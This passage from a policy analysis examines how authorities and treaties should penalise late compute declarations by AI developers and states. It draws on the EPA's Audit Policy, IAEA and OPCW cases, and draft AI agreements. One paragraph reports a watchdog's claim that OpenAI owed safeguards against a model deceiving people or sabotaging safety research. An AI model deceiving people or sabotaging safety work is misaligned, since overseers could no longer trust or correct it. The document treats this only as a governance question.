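A low penalty for late reports keeps developers willing to file, but it may also make them willing to file late. The best-known evidence is *A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000), a 20-week field experiment at 10 private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, in 1998. The centres closed at 4 p.m., and a teacher had to stay with the children when parents came late. For the first four weeks, the researchers only counted late arrivals. At the start of the fifth week, six randomly selected centres announced a fine of 10 shekels (about $2.70) per child for parents who were 10 minutes late or more. The other four centres were the control group and had no fine. The six centres withdrew the fine at the start of the seventeenth week.

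These are the average numbers of late arrivals per centre each week, worked out from the published figures for each centre.

| Period | Six centres with the fine | Four centres without it |
|---|---|---|
| Weeks 1–4, before the fine | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| Weeks 5–16, during the fine | 16.4 | 9.2 |
| Weeks 17–20, after its removal | 18.7 | 8.3 |

Lateness roughly doubled when the fine began, and it did not fall when the fine ended. Gneezy and Rustichini offer two explanations and say that their data do not show which is right. One is that parents inferred from the 10-shekel fine that nothing worse would happen to them. The contract had not specified what would happen to parents who came late, so they may have feared something serious, such as losing their place. The other is that parents had seen the teacher's extra time as a favour that they should not abuse, and the fine led them to see it as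 a service they could buy.

The study has limits that matter when applying it to companies. The fine was small compared with the monthly fee of 1,400 shekels, and parents knew that the centre would notice every late arrival. Gneezy and Rustichini accept that a large enough fine would reduce lateness. They mention that some day-care centres in the United States charge large fees in proportion to the delay and seem to have few late parents, but they had not measured this. The experiment also covered only ten centres in one part of one city.

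The second explanation probably applies less to a large AI developer than to a parent, because a company's lawyers are unlikely to feel guilty towards a regulator. Guilt or pride may still matter inside the company. For example, an engineer who would have pressed for an early notice might stop when told that the fine is in the budget. The first explanation applies more easily. With a published rate of $1,000 a day, every developer knows what lateness costs, and if the law specifies nothing else, a finance department can treat the fine as a fee. The example run uses about $450,000 worth of chip time a day, so even a fine of $10,000 a day would add only about 2%.

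The late penalty therefore needs a lower limit as well as an upper one. Suppose each day without the authority's questions is worth $40,000 to the developer. The developer then gains $30,000 for each day it waits if the penalty is $10,000 a day, but loses $10,000 if the penalty is $50,000. The concealment penalty may not make up for a late penalty that is too low, because the authority may be unable to prove that the delay was deliberate. With these figures, a rate of about $50,000 a day makes deliberate delay unprofitable, while filing remains worthwhile until day 120.

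Such a rate does not always exist. If a company gained $100,000 from each day of delay, the late penalty would have to exceed $10.6 million over the 106 days to deter it, but above $6 million, not reporting becomes cheaper than reporting late. The authority would then have to raise the penalty for concealment or the chance of detecting it before raising the daily rate, because a higher daily rate alone would lead late filers not to report at all.

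An authority can also keep developers from thinking that a low late penalty is the worst they face. It could publish the concealment penalty alongside the daily rate, and move developers that are repeatedly late to a higher rate. Stigler's argument about first offenders supports the higher rate. A first offence may be almost accidental, so a heavy penalty achieves little, while each further offence gives better evidence of how the offender is likely to behave.

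### Leniency under the EPA's Audit Policy

The fullest evidence on self-reporting by companies comes from the EPA, which adopted its Audit Policy in 1995. Pfaff and Sanchirico explain that an EPA fine has one part that recovers the money the company saved by breaking the rule and a "gravity" part that punishes the breach. The EPA waives the whole gravity part if a company finds a violation through systematic audits, discloses it within 21 days without prompting, corrects it within 60 days, takes steps to prevent a repeat and cooperates. It waives 75% if the company found the violation some other way but meets the other conditions. Repeated violations and those that cause serious harm do not qualify.

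By October 1999, about 670 organisations had accepted the offer and disclosed actual or potential violations at more than 2,700 facilities. *Corporate Self-Policing and the Environment* compared 551 companies that used the policy between 1998 and 2000 with 551 violators that did not, and found that large companies were more likely to use it than small ones.

Most of what they disclosed was minor. Pfaff and Sanchirico compared about 3,400 violations disclosed under the policy between 1994 and 1999 with those the EPA found through ordinary enforcement. Failures to report or keep records made up 91.5% of the disclosed violations and 17% of those the EPA found. The average fine before any discount was $5,674 per disclosed violation, against $17,800 in the EPA's ordinary administrative cases. In one case the EPA publicised, the telephone company GTE disclosed 600 violations at 314 sites, and 511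 of the violations were failures to notify the authorities about batteries containing sulphuric acid.

Pfaff and Sanchirico's leading explanation resembles the model above. If the EPA waives a share *x* of the fine and would otherwise have found the violation with probability *p*, a company should disclose when *x* is greater than 1 − *p*. With a 20% chance of detection, the EPA has to waive more than 80%. It can easily do so for a missing form, because leaving out the form saves hardly any money and nearly the whole fine is gravity. GTE paid $52,264 for its savings, and the EPA waived the other $2.38 million, about 98% of the total. A company that has put off buying pollution equipment may have saved so much that waiving the entire gravity part would still remove less than 80% of its fine.

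They also consider the possibility that companies may disclose minor violations to distract the EPA from something worse. They cannot test either explanation with their data. However, *Consequences of Environmental Self-Policing* found that facilities that disclosed violations faced fewer inspections afterwards, so a company with something to hide could gain from disclosing a minor violation. An AI authority could reduce that incentive by keeping its inspection decisions separate from its penalty discounts.

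The skew towards paperwork is partly good news for compute reporting, because a late notice for a lawful run is the kind of violation that companies disclosed. Filing late also saves a developer almost no money, so the authority would have little to recover. But a developer that skipped expensive safety tests is like the company that put off buying equipment, and the policy's record gives little reason to expect such a developer to confess.

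### Whether disclosers later complied better

The evidence on how facilities behave after disclosing violations is mixed but somewhat favourable. *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2008) matched 688 facilities that had disclosed violations with others in the same industries that had similar recent records of inspections, violations and enforcement. After disclosing, facilities had about 20% fewer accidental and other abnormal releases of toxic chemicals than the comparison group (0.35 fewer a year, from an average of 1.7). Regulators also inspected them 17% less often.

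Abnormal releases fell by 23% at facilities that already had clean records. They fell by 7% at facilities with recent violations, a drop that could easily have been chance. Regulators seem to have noticed the difference, because they reduced inspections only for the facilities with clean records. The final version of the study, by Toffel and Short (2011), also concludes that disclosers improved their compliance and environmental performance.

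Despite the matching, the facilities that disclosed may already have been planning to improve. Other studies of the Audit Policy suggested that it did not raise compliance rates, according to a project summary published by the EPA. Even going by the favourable results, a self-report is more informative about a company that already had a good record than about one that did not. An AI authority could reasonably give a developer the full discount and few extra checks for its first late notice. A developer with earlier violations could get the same discount but no relief from inspection.

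Researchers also disagree about whether inspections make companies more willing to disclose. *Corporate Self-Policing and the Environment* found no evidence that they do, while Toffel and Short cite earlier work in which facilities under recent scrutiny disclosed more. The second result fits the model, since more inspections should raise the chance of detection. Jodi Short later studied hundreds of facilities covered by the Clean Air Act to see what happened after companies promised to police themselves. She found that watching those companies was more effective than warning them, according to Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Virtue or Else*. If an authority offered late developers a discount and then stopped checking on them, it would be giving up the part of the arrangement that has better evidence.

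## How would an international agreement handle late declarations?

All the penalties discussed so far depend on an authority that can collect a fine. The parties to an international agreement would be states, and no international court can fine a state without its consent, which EU members have given to the EU's court. No treaty yet limits training compute, so this section draws on nuclear and chemical weapons treaties, which are in force but are only analogies, and on researchers' drafts, which no government has adopted.

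A state that breaches an international agreement faces mainly political consequences. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) considers an agreement between NATO members and China that caps training compute. Violations might lead to sanctions or a referral to the UN Security Council, but Finke expects the material consequences to be minor for great powers and treats avoiding damage to their reputation as their main reason to comply.

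An accusation of breach can also end the agreement. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state may terminate a two-party treaty if the other party commits a "material breach", which includes violating a provision essential to the treaty's purpose. The United States left the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 2019, citing Russian non-compliance. Governments therefore have a reason to call a late declaration a material breach when they want to leave an AI agreement, and to treat real concealment as a clerical delay when they want to keep it.

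### Nuclear safeguards, from a query to a finding

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states without nuclear weapons use their nuclear material only for peaceful purposes. Under its standard safeguards agreement, a state must report changes in its stocks within 30 days of the end of the month in which they occur. If a report is late or doesn't add up, the agency can escalate in steps:

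1. Agency staff compare the report with their own records and ask the state to explain or correct it.
2. Inspectors visit declared sites, where they count items, check seals and take samples. If the state has accepted an Additional Protocol, which widens the agency's access, they can also visit other locations, usually at 24 hours' notice.
3. If that is not enough, the agency can ask for a special inspection, with access to further places and information.
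4. The director general reports unresolved problems to the Board of Governors, which has 35 member states. The board can call on the state to act urgently.
5. The board votes on whether the state is in non-compliance. It reports such a finding to all IAEA members, the Security Council and the UN General Assembly.
6. The Security Council decides whether to impose sanctions. The IAEA itself can do little more than withdraw its assistance and suspend the state's membership privileges.

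Neither the IAEA's statute nor the standard agreement defines non-compliance or sets a number of days after which a late report counts as non-compliance. The board decides case by case.

Stronger measures may prompt a state to leave the agreement. In February 1993 the IAEA demanded a special inspection of two sites in North Korea, which refused and announced in March that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The IAEA's board did not find North Korea non-compliant until April. North Korea suspended that withdrawal but announced a final one in 2003, which the UN does not recognise as legitimate, according to Finke.

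An AI agreement would also have to choose when a data centre must be declared. If the deadline depended on first use, a state could lawfully keep a site secret throughout its construction. Iran was not yet late in declaring its enrichment plant at Natanz when an exile group revealed it in August 2002, because its safeguards rules required design information only 180 days before nuclear material entered a new plant. The IAEA had already begun asking states to report as soon as they decided to build. Iran accepted this earlier deadline in 2003 and stopped applying it in 2007, although the agency held that a state could not drop the rule on its own.

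### South Korea and Iran

In August 2004, South Korea told the IAEA that its scientists had enriched uranium with lasers in 2000 without declaring it. They had produced about 200 milligrams, with an average enrichment of 10% and a maximum of 77%. It contained roughly 20 milligrams of uranium-235, less than a millionth of the 25 kilograms the agency treats as enough for a weapon. Scientists had also separated less than a gram of plutonium in the early 1980s. South Korea disclosed the work with its first declaration under the Additional Protocol, but it had earlier refused inspectors' requests to visit the laser laboratory, so the disclosure was not entirely spontaneous.

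The board discussed the case that November. It called the failure to report a serious concern, noted the small quantities and South Korea's cooperation, and did not find the country in non-compliance.

Iran's undeclared work was more extensive. In November 2003 the IAEA reported that Iran had failed for many years to declare imported uranium, enrichment tests with centrifuges and lasers, and the separation of a small amount of plutonium. Iran had also given inspectors explanations that it later had to change. Even so, the IAEA's board waited almost two years while Britain, France and Germany negotiated with Iran. It found Iran in non-compliance in September 2005 by 22 votes to one, with 12 abstentions, and referred the case to the Security Council the following February.

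In *Exposing Nuclear Non-Compliance* (2009), Pierre Goldschmidt, a former head of the IAEA's safeguards department, criticised the board as inconsistent and argued that political considerations had kept it from making a finding against South Korea. South Korea was a close American ally, while the United States had pressed for action against Iran for years.

The criticism is partly persuasive. The scale and duration of Iran's programme, and its false explanations, justified a much stronger response. But those facts only affect how serious a breach is, and South Korea had also failed to declare material that its agreement covered. The board had a milder option, which it had used with Libya in March 2004. It found Libya in non-compliance, praised the country for disclosing its weapons programme, and reported the matter to the Security Council for information only. If an AI agreement followed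 this example, its governing body could record every proven breach and still respond mildly to a state that came forward. Recording every proven breach would also make it harder to excuse allies.

### Overdue chemical declarations

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) treats late declarations as routine. States must declare each year's activities with certain chemicals within 90 days after the year ends, so declarations for 2025 were due on 31 March 2026. OPCW (2026) lists 66 states with declarable activities and six more with "nil declarations", meaning they had nothing to declare.

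In November 2007, the OPCW's Executive Council decided to ask states that expect to miss a declaration deadline to explain why and say whether they need help. OPCW staff regularly report to the council on which states file on time. The *Status Report on the Timely Submission by States Parties of Declarations* (2025) covers January to May 2025, and an earlier report covers all of 2024. A late state can expect reminders, offers of help and some embarrassment in front of other governments, but not a fine.

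Even a powerful state can be very late without hiding anything. The United States joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997 but submitted its first chemical industry declarations roughly three years late, because Congress and federal agencies first had to pass laws and rules requiring companies to report. The same delay could easily happen with AI chips, most of which belong to private companies.

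This routine works because the OPCW can follow up with each of about 70 states and knows from earlier declarations what to expect. The routine would not reveal a plant that a state had never declared.

Syria received a harsher penalty, but only after using chemical weapons and concealing what remained of them. It joined the convention in 2013 with an incomplete declaration and went on using the weapons. In July 2020 the Executive Council gave it 90 days to declare its remaining weapons and production sites, among other steps, and it failed to do so. Even then, members suspended only its voting rights and its right to hold office in the organisation, in April 2021, as the think tank FDD (2025) recounts.

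### What the draft AI agreements require

The most detailed draft is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. It was published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that believes superintelligent AI would probably cause human extinction. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) is shorter and sets the same main cap.

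| | Miotti | Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Training banned above | 10^24 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP, or 10^23 for further training of existing models |
| What states must declare | The amount and location of large concentrations of advanced hardware | Chip clusters more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, training runs above 10^22 FLOP, and planned chip transfers |
| Deadline | None | 120 days for the first register of clusters, then updates at least every 90 days. Runs before they start, and transfers 14 days ahead |
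| Who decides whether a state is in breach | No single body. States settle disputes by negotiation | An Executive Council, at first only the United States and China |
| What can follow | States report suspected dangerous development to the Security Council | Extra monitoring, surrender of hardware, sanctions, and in the last resort sabotage or military strikes |
| Rule for late declarations | None | None |

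Miotti's text sets no due date for hardware declarations, so one can hardly be late. The MIRI draft sets several precise deadlines but does not specify what happens when a state misses one. A register delivered on day 121, one day late, and a secret data centre therefore both count simply as violations of the same article.

Late reports of training runs raise a more serious problem. The MIRI draft presumes that AI development is aimed at superintelligence if it is unauthorised and violates "the limits described in Article IV". That article bans runs above 10^24 FLOP, but it also requires each state to report any run above 10^22 FLOP within its jurisdiction before the run starts, and inspectors must approve it first. Suppose a laboratory begins a permitted type of run on Monday and its government reports it on Tuesday. If the "limits" include the approval rule, the draft presumes that the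 laboratory is building superintelligence. This could happen to a fairly small laboratory, since Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100 chips could complete a run of 10^22 FLOP in about a week.

The presumption matters because it could help justify "Protective Actions", which the draft lets any member state take against activities aimed at superintelligence that violate the agreement. These actions include cyberattacks and military strikes. The draft requires credible evidence, proportionality and, outside emergencies, milder measures first, and the Executive Council reviews each action. A late declaration alone is unlikely to lead to a military strike, but a member could cite the presumption in a dispute that was really about something else. The more sensible reading is that the "limits" are the bans on large runs, and a short amendment could make that explicit.

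The Executive Council decides by consensus, even when one of its members is accused of a breach, so the United States or China could block a finding against itself. The Council also needs consensus to approve a challenge inspection, which is a short-notice visit to a suspected site. A smaller state that filed late could not protect itself this way, so the Council would be open to the criticism that Goldschmidt made of the IAEA.

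MIRI also sketches a gradual route to the full agreement. In an early stage, the United States and China would notify each other of training runs above agreed thresholds, without yet banning any. A late notice at that stage would break only a reporting commitment, but once the cap took effect, it could conceal a banned run. Governments could use the early stage to learn how often honest declarations arrive late. This is some way off because the political will for the agreement does not exist, as Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in the version published in conference proceedings in July.

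Two other proposals define the breach differently. *Keep the Future Human* (2023), by Anthony Aguirre, would require the custodians of AI hardware to report its computation to national and international agencies. Later, the hardware would also report directly to the international agency. A missing report from the hardware would point to a malfunction or tampering, so custodians could no longer blame forgetfulness. However, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found that proposals of this kind depend on metering and verification tools that are not yet reliable enough. Existential Risk Observatory's *New AI safety treaty paper out* describes a treaty that would pause AI development when government safety institutes judge the risks unacceptable. Because a lawful run could become prohibited overnight, an honest government would need a little time to find and stop the runs in its territory.

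States that dislike how an agreement treats them can leave. The MIRI draft requires 12 months' notice, during which the departing state must remove its large chip clusters or make them permanently inoperable. Finke recommends only four months, based on how quickly a rival outside the agreement could build a frontier data centre. Finke also argues that states are more likely to violate an agreement that leaves them too little sovereignty. A state accused of concealment because it filed a declaration late might reasonably prefer Finke's easier exit terms.

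### Undeclared uses and undeclared sites

Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways to verify an AI agreement: security features in the chips, devices that record traffic between chips, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Each of these six "layers" is meant to catch both false declarations and missing ones. The missing ones are of two kinds:

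- an undeclared use, such as a secret training run in a data centre that the state has declared
- an undeclared site, such as a computing cluster that inspectors do not know exists

An undeclared site is usually stronger evidence of a state's intent than misuse of a declared one. A large site takes months to build and needs land, power and thousands of chips, so many officials have to approve it or ignore it. Leaving it off the register also keeps inspectors from checking what happens inside. A company can misuse a declared data centre for a week without its government knowing, and the cause may simply be a mislabelled job or a fault in the logs. Inspectors can also return to a declared site and check.

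This inference is based on how data centres are built, and nobody has tested it. It is weaker for small sites. The MIRI threshold of 16 H100s is about $500,000 worth of chips, and a university department could own that many without its government noticing. Governments may not have complete information about larger sites either. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, Epoch AI traced about 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that owned them, but its survey of large data centres located only 15% of the chips. A first register compiled in good faith could easily have gaps.

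Baker and colleagues suggest a way to separate a company's fault from its government's. A host government should normally learn of a violation on its territory before foreign inspectors do, so the company is to blame if the government reports the violation, but the government may be complicit if it stays silent. However, a government with few technical staff might stay silent because it did not know about the violation.

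Hidden sites also matter because a careful cheater will choose whatever method is hardest to detect. If inspectors have a 90% chance of catching a banned run in a declared data centre and a 30% chance of finding a hidden site, the cheater will build the hidden site. The agreement's real detection rate is then about 30%, however good the monitoring of declared sites becomes. *How to Catch a GPU* predicts that, as dangerous models need fewer chips, the search for hidden sites will be the first part of enforcement to fail.

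### A data centre declared 60 days late

Suppose a state has joined the MIRI agreement and its first register of chip clusters is due on day 120. The register omits a data centre with 9,400 H100 chips, the number needed for the 90-day example run. The state declares the data centre on day 180, before anyone has asked about it.

The delay matters far more here than in the EU example because the declaration concerns the hardware. At the pace of the example run, the site could pass the 10^22 FLOP reporting threshold in 36 minutes and the 10^24 FLOP ban threshold in two and a half days. Over 60 days it could perform 2.4×10^25 FLOP, 24 times the ban threshold. The ban also applied before day 120, but the state had until then to finish compiling its register. The other members therefore need to know what the chips were doing.

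The site's size makes the state's motive harder to judge. *How to Catch a GPU* puts the limit of reliable satellite detection at about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s. A government hiding this site could not have been sure that rivals would miss it, so it might have declared the site because it feared discovery. South Korea's disclosure in 2004 raised similar doubt about its motive.

A rival could raise its concern on day 181. Under the draft, the declaring state would have 36 hours to acknowledge the concern and five days to explain. If the rival was not satisfied, the Executive Council could approve a challenge inspection, and the state would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours. Inspectors could enter the building about a week after the declaration if the United States and China both agreed.

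Suppose the state explains that it surveyed only technology firms and so missed the data centre, which belongs to its national oil company. Suppose also that sales records show the company bought the chips openly, and that compute accounting, described earlier, matches nearly all the chip time to geological modelling. The late declaration would then be an administrative failure. It would be sensible to respond much as the OPCW does, by recording the explanation, helping the state with its next survey and perhaps carrying out an extra inspection.

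Now suppose the chips came through shell companies, the logs for days 130 to 150 are missing, and workers report that managers told them to avoid foreign visitors. These facts suggest concealment but do not prove that anyone broke the training ban. The Executive Council could order closer monitoring at once and keep looking for a trained model. If it found one above 10^24 FLOP, the state would have committed a substantive violation, even if the oil company had trained the model without the government's knowledge.

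The state could also make the legal argument that register updates are partly for correcting omissions, and that it corrected this one a month early. The draft requires an updated register at least every 90 days, so the next one was due by day 210 at the latest. The other members could reply that the draft sets a 120-day deadline for locating every large cluster, and that updates are for later changes. They are probably right about the text. But if the agreement is meant to encourage states to correct their registers, it should give them some credit for doing so before anyone asks.

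### Assistance or punishment?

How strictly an agreement should treat a state that declares late depends partly on why states break treaties, which is disputed. Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argued in *On Compliance* (1993) that states generally intend to keep the agreements they sign. They traced most non-compliance to ambiguous treaty language, governments' limited capacity to carry out their promises, and the time that social and economic changes take. They considered sanctions costly, hard to organise and rarely used, and favoured managing compliance through transparency, discussion and technical help. Under the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals, one of their examples, many of the states that failed to report their data were developing countries that could not do so without assistance.

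George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied in *Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?* (1996). They accepted that compliance was generally high and that states seldom enforced treaties by punishment, but argued that this was mainly because most treaties are shallow. They defined an agreement's depth as how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. A shallow treaty requires little change, so states comply with little enforcement. The deeper the agreement, the more a state can gain by cheating while others comply, and the larger the punishment needed to remove that gain. A record of good compliance without sanctions therefore does not show that states would comply with a deeper agreement without them.

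Governments choose which treaties to sign and avoid commitments they expect to break, so researchers cannot test either argument simply by comparing shallow treaties with deep ones.

A ban on training above 10^24 FLOP would demand far deeper cooperation than an annual report on industrial chemicals, which requires fairly little of most countries. Dozens of models already exceed the EU's reporting threshold, which is ten times higher than that limit. A government that secretly trained a larger model while its rivals kept to the ban might expect an enormous military or economic advantage. If Downs and colleagues are right, reminders and technical help would not deter it.

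An agreement could manage late declarations, as Chayes and Chayes suggest, and punish banned training, as Downs and colleagues suggest. This works for a notice about a permitted run at a site that inspectors already monitor, where the state gains little from being late. It works less well for the register of sites, because a state that wants to break the cap needs undeclared chips and so has as much incentive to break the duty to declare them as to break the cap.

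The depth argument implies that members should quickly find out what a state could have gained by filing its register late, but it doesn't require them to punish every delay. In the oil company's case, inspectors can rule out most of the possible gain by accounting for the chips' time. If they cannot, the other members have good reason to impose burdens such as intrusive monitoring before they can prove intent. Stigler's point about marginal deterrence also applies to states, because a state that expects sanctions for honest lateness has less to lose by continuing to hide.

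### If the limit is on capability

A compute cap at least makes a substantive violation easy to define. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence, with thresholds based partly on a measure called perplexity (NDTV Profit, *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question*, 2026). Companies would share these limits as standards, but an agreement between states could use the same measure. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested the idea about a week earlier without specifying an initial limit (do Rosario, *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development*, 2026).

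Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower figure is better. If a model on average gives the correct next token a probability of one in four, its perplexity is 4. Formally, for a text of *N* tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(sum of the log probabilities of the correct tokens) ÷ *N*).

A model's perplexity depends on how it divides text into tokens. If one model has a perplexity of 4, another that assigns the same total probability to the same text but divides it into half as many tokens has a perplexity of 16. Developers can correct for this by measuring per character, but they would also have to agree on the test text and keep it out of the training data. A developer could therefore declare a figure that is correct by its own method but still misleading.

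Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, welcomed perplexity as a step towards a common measure but wanted the law to set the rules. It also reports that Pachocki himself acknowledged that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and does not capture gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A developer could therefore stay nominally within the limit while building a model that the limit was meant to prevent, and it would be unclear whether the developer had committed a breach.

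A capability limit would also make lateness harder to define. Developers can estimate compute before a run starts, but they can only forecast perplexity until they have a model to test. If the duty to declare began when a test showed that the model had crossed the limit, a developer could delay declaring by putting off the test. An agreement could prevent this by requiring a test after every set amount of training compute, so that each declaration would again have a due date. OpenAI's essay does not address such details, and Diario TI notes that it does not specify who would verify the limits or what would happen to a company that broke them.

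## Does separating the two make the rules easier to enforce?

For an authority that can impose fines, separate penalties for late reports and dangerous development are worth having only if they help it prove violations and find hidden runs. The argument that they do has three premises:

- An authority can prove a missed deadline from records, while proof of danger takes expert evidence.
- An agency can impose a small penalty quickly, while a large one calls for a fuller hearing.
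- Routine enforcement of deadlines makes the register complete enough for a missing entry to stand out.

Nobody has tested this argument on compute declarations. The AI cases so far concern safety documents and incidents, not late notices of training runs.

### Proving a date and proving a danger

If the law fixes the due date, an authority can prove lateness by comparing two dates, as a tax office does. Lateness is harder to prove for the EU notice, because its deadline depends on when the developer knew that its run would cross the threshold. The Commission would need the developer's forecasts to prove the breach, but not evidence about what the model could do.

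A dispute in California shows how much more it takes to enforce a safety rule than a reporting deadline. In *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, Nolan (2026) reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 when it released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex that February. OpenAI had rated the model a "high" cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project said that under the company's own safety framework, this rating required extra safeguards against the model deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place.

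OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only for models that could also work independently for long periods, which it believed this one could not do. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had no definitive test for such independence, so it relied on substitute tests and its experts' judgement. The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no authority had established a violation as of 10 February 2026. To win such a case, the state would have to show both what the framework meant and what the model could do.

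Showing that a safety report came out after the model it describes is much simpler. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published its model card, a short account of the model's tests and limits, about three weeks later. That August, 60 British lawmakers accused Google of breaking a pledge it had made at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, but the company said it was keeping its commitments. Anyone could check both dates, but people could still argue about whether the deadline had passed, because Google had called the first release experimental. The pledge was voluntary, so no authority could fine Google for breaking it. SB 53 now requires a transparency report before deployment, so a similar gap could lead to a penalty.

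### Small penalties and quick procedures

New York's RAISE Act already lets an office impose the daily penalty for a missing disclosure statement itself, while the larger penalties require a court. A 46-day delay would cost a company $46,000. A short procedure is acceptable for this penalty because, if the office made a mistake, the company would lose little while it challenged the decision. An order to pause the example run would need a much more thorough procedure, because the pause would cost the developer far more every day.

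Federal agencies in the United States have another reason to treat late reports and false ones differently. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that defendants are entitled to a jury when the Securities and Exchange Commission seeks civil penalties for fraud, because the claim resembles an old court action for deceit. Failing to file a form doesn't clearly resemble any such action. Congress could therefore probably let an agency charge a late fee itself, but a developer accused of lying about a training run might be able to insist on a jury. The lower penalty tiers in New York's law and the FRONTIER Act don't separate late reports from false ones.

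In the EU, a lower maximum fine would not by itself make cases faster, because the European Commission must follow the same steps for every fine under Article 101. For example, it must give the provider access to the file, which normally means showing the unredacted documents to named outside lawyers and experts, who may not pass them on to the provider. The file in a late-notice case might contain some emails and a cloud contract, while the file in a safety case could contain source code, test results and other companies' secrets, and the parties could spend months arguing over access to it. Late-notice cases should therefore be shorter, but a legislature that wanted them to take weeks would also have to write a simpler procedure.

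### Finding the missing entries

Getting honest developers to file makes hidden runs easier to find, because each one that files is one fewer false lead. In an invented example, 100 developers owe notices and four of them are hiding runs. If the authority ignores deadlines, perhaps 30 of the other 96 never file. An investigator who compares the register with chip sales then finds 34 developers missing, and only 12% of them are hiding runs. If reminders and small fines cut the 30 to four, the investigator finds eight missing developers, and half of them are hiding runs.

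The investigator can do this only with a second list for comparison. In August 2026, outside researchers could judge that 20 models lacked a public training-data summary because they could see which models were on the market. The AI Office knew whom to question for the same reason. Nobody has an equivalent list of unreleased training runs. Cloud bills and chip inventories could supply part of one if the Commission could be sure of getting them. Until then, this premise is the weakest of the three. A well-kept register would show which known developers are late, but an authority could still miss a run that left no trace in any other record.

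### Facebook's false statement about WhatsApp

An authority can also use a reporting rule to punish a false or missing report when it cannot prove a substantive violation. The best-known large penalty for a misleading filing, the EU's 2017 fine on Facebook, shows how such a rule works, although the Commission did not impose it as a fallback after losing a bigger case.

When Facebook notified the European Commission in August 2014 that it planned to buy WhatsApp, it said it could not reliably match users' accounts on the two services automatically. It repeated this in reply to a request for information that September, and the Commission approved the purchase on 3 October. Two years later, WhatsApp announced that it might link its users' phone numbers to their Facebook identities. *Commission fines Facebook €110 million for providing misleading information about WhatsApp takeover* (2017) reports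 the Commission's finding that such matching was already technically possible in 2014 and that Facebook staff knew it.

Facebook said its errors were unintentional (Fortune, 2017). The Commission did not need to prove intent, because the merger rules also punish negligence, and it found Facebook "at least negligent". It also did not need to show that the merger had harmed anyone. In 2014 it had found no competition problem even if matching were possible, so the false statement had not affected its decision. It fined Facebook anyway, because the statement had left it without all the relevant information.

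An AI authority could use a rule like this against a developer that declared 9×10^24 FLOP for a run of 3.6×10^25. It would need the training logs and evidence of carelessness, but it could impose the fine even if tests of the model were inconclusive. Enforcement is also fairly quick when the company cooperates. Facebook admitted the infringement and gave up its rights to see the file and have an oral hearing, and the Commission reached its decision five months after sending its formal objections.

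Whether a low maximum fine would have removed this tool depends on how low it is. The limit was 1% of turnover, or $276 million based on Facebook's 2016 results. That is low for EU merger law, which allows fines of up to 10% for completing a merger without approval, but it was enough for a fine of €110 million. Cleary Gottlieb's *European Commission Fines Facebook €110 Million for Providing Misleading Information* (2017) explains that before 2004 the Commission could charge no more than €50,000. It lists fines of €50,000 for Sanofi, two fines of €50,000 for Deutsche Post, €40,000 for KLM and €3,000 for the brewer Anheuser-Busch. Under those rules, Facebook's two infringements would have cost it at most €100,000, less than a thousandth of what it paid.

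A low daily rate has much the same effect as the old limit. About 1,000 days passed between Facebook's notification and the fine. At the $1,000 a day that New York charges for false information in a disclosure statement, the penalty would come to about $1 million, and at the FRONTIER Act's rate, about $10 million. A legislature can therefore set a low maximum for late declarations without losing much, as long as that maximum doesn't apply to false ones. The EU has kept turnover-based fines for AI, and Article 101 allows up to 3% of turnover for a misleading answer.

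Officials who suspect that a model is dangerous but cannot prove it may be tempted to raise the fine for a late notice, which would punish the developer for a danger nobody had established. To prevent this, the authority should base the fine on the reporting violation itself, considering how late the notice was, how careless the developer was and what officials would have done with an accurate notice. It can keep investigating the suspected danger separately. The Commission has taken a similar course with the online retailer Temu. Sorainen (2026) describes a preliminary finding that Temu failed to comply with several requests for information in an inquiry under the EU's rules on foreign subsidies. The Commission can pursue that failure whether or not it proves that Temu received an unlawful subsidy.

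### When a serious case ends as paperwork

If a reporting violation is easy to prove, an authority may be tempted to collect a fine for the late notice, announce a success and never finish the harder safety case. The AI Office has practical reasons to do this. In July 2026 it had only 34 people in its regulation and compliance team and 38 in its AI safety team, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). The same article says President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies after it fined Google under the Digital Markets Act. A modest fine for a late report would cause less of a quarrel with Washington than an order to withdraw a model.

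Agence Europe reported that the consumer organisation BEUC welcomed Facebook's fine but regretted that the Commission had not reconsidered the merger itself. Cleary Gottlieb notes that the Commission could have revoked its approval and reviewed the deal again. The Commission had a reasonable justification for not doing so in its 2014 analysis, and outsiders could judge that justification because it was published. If an authority settles a case without giving reasons, outsiders can't tell whether the decision was sound or merely convenient.

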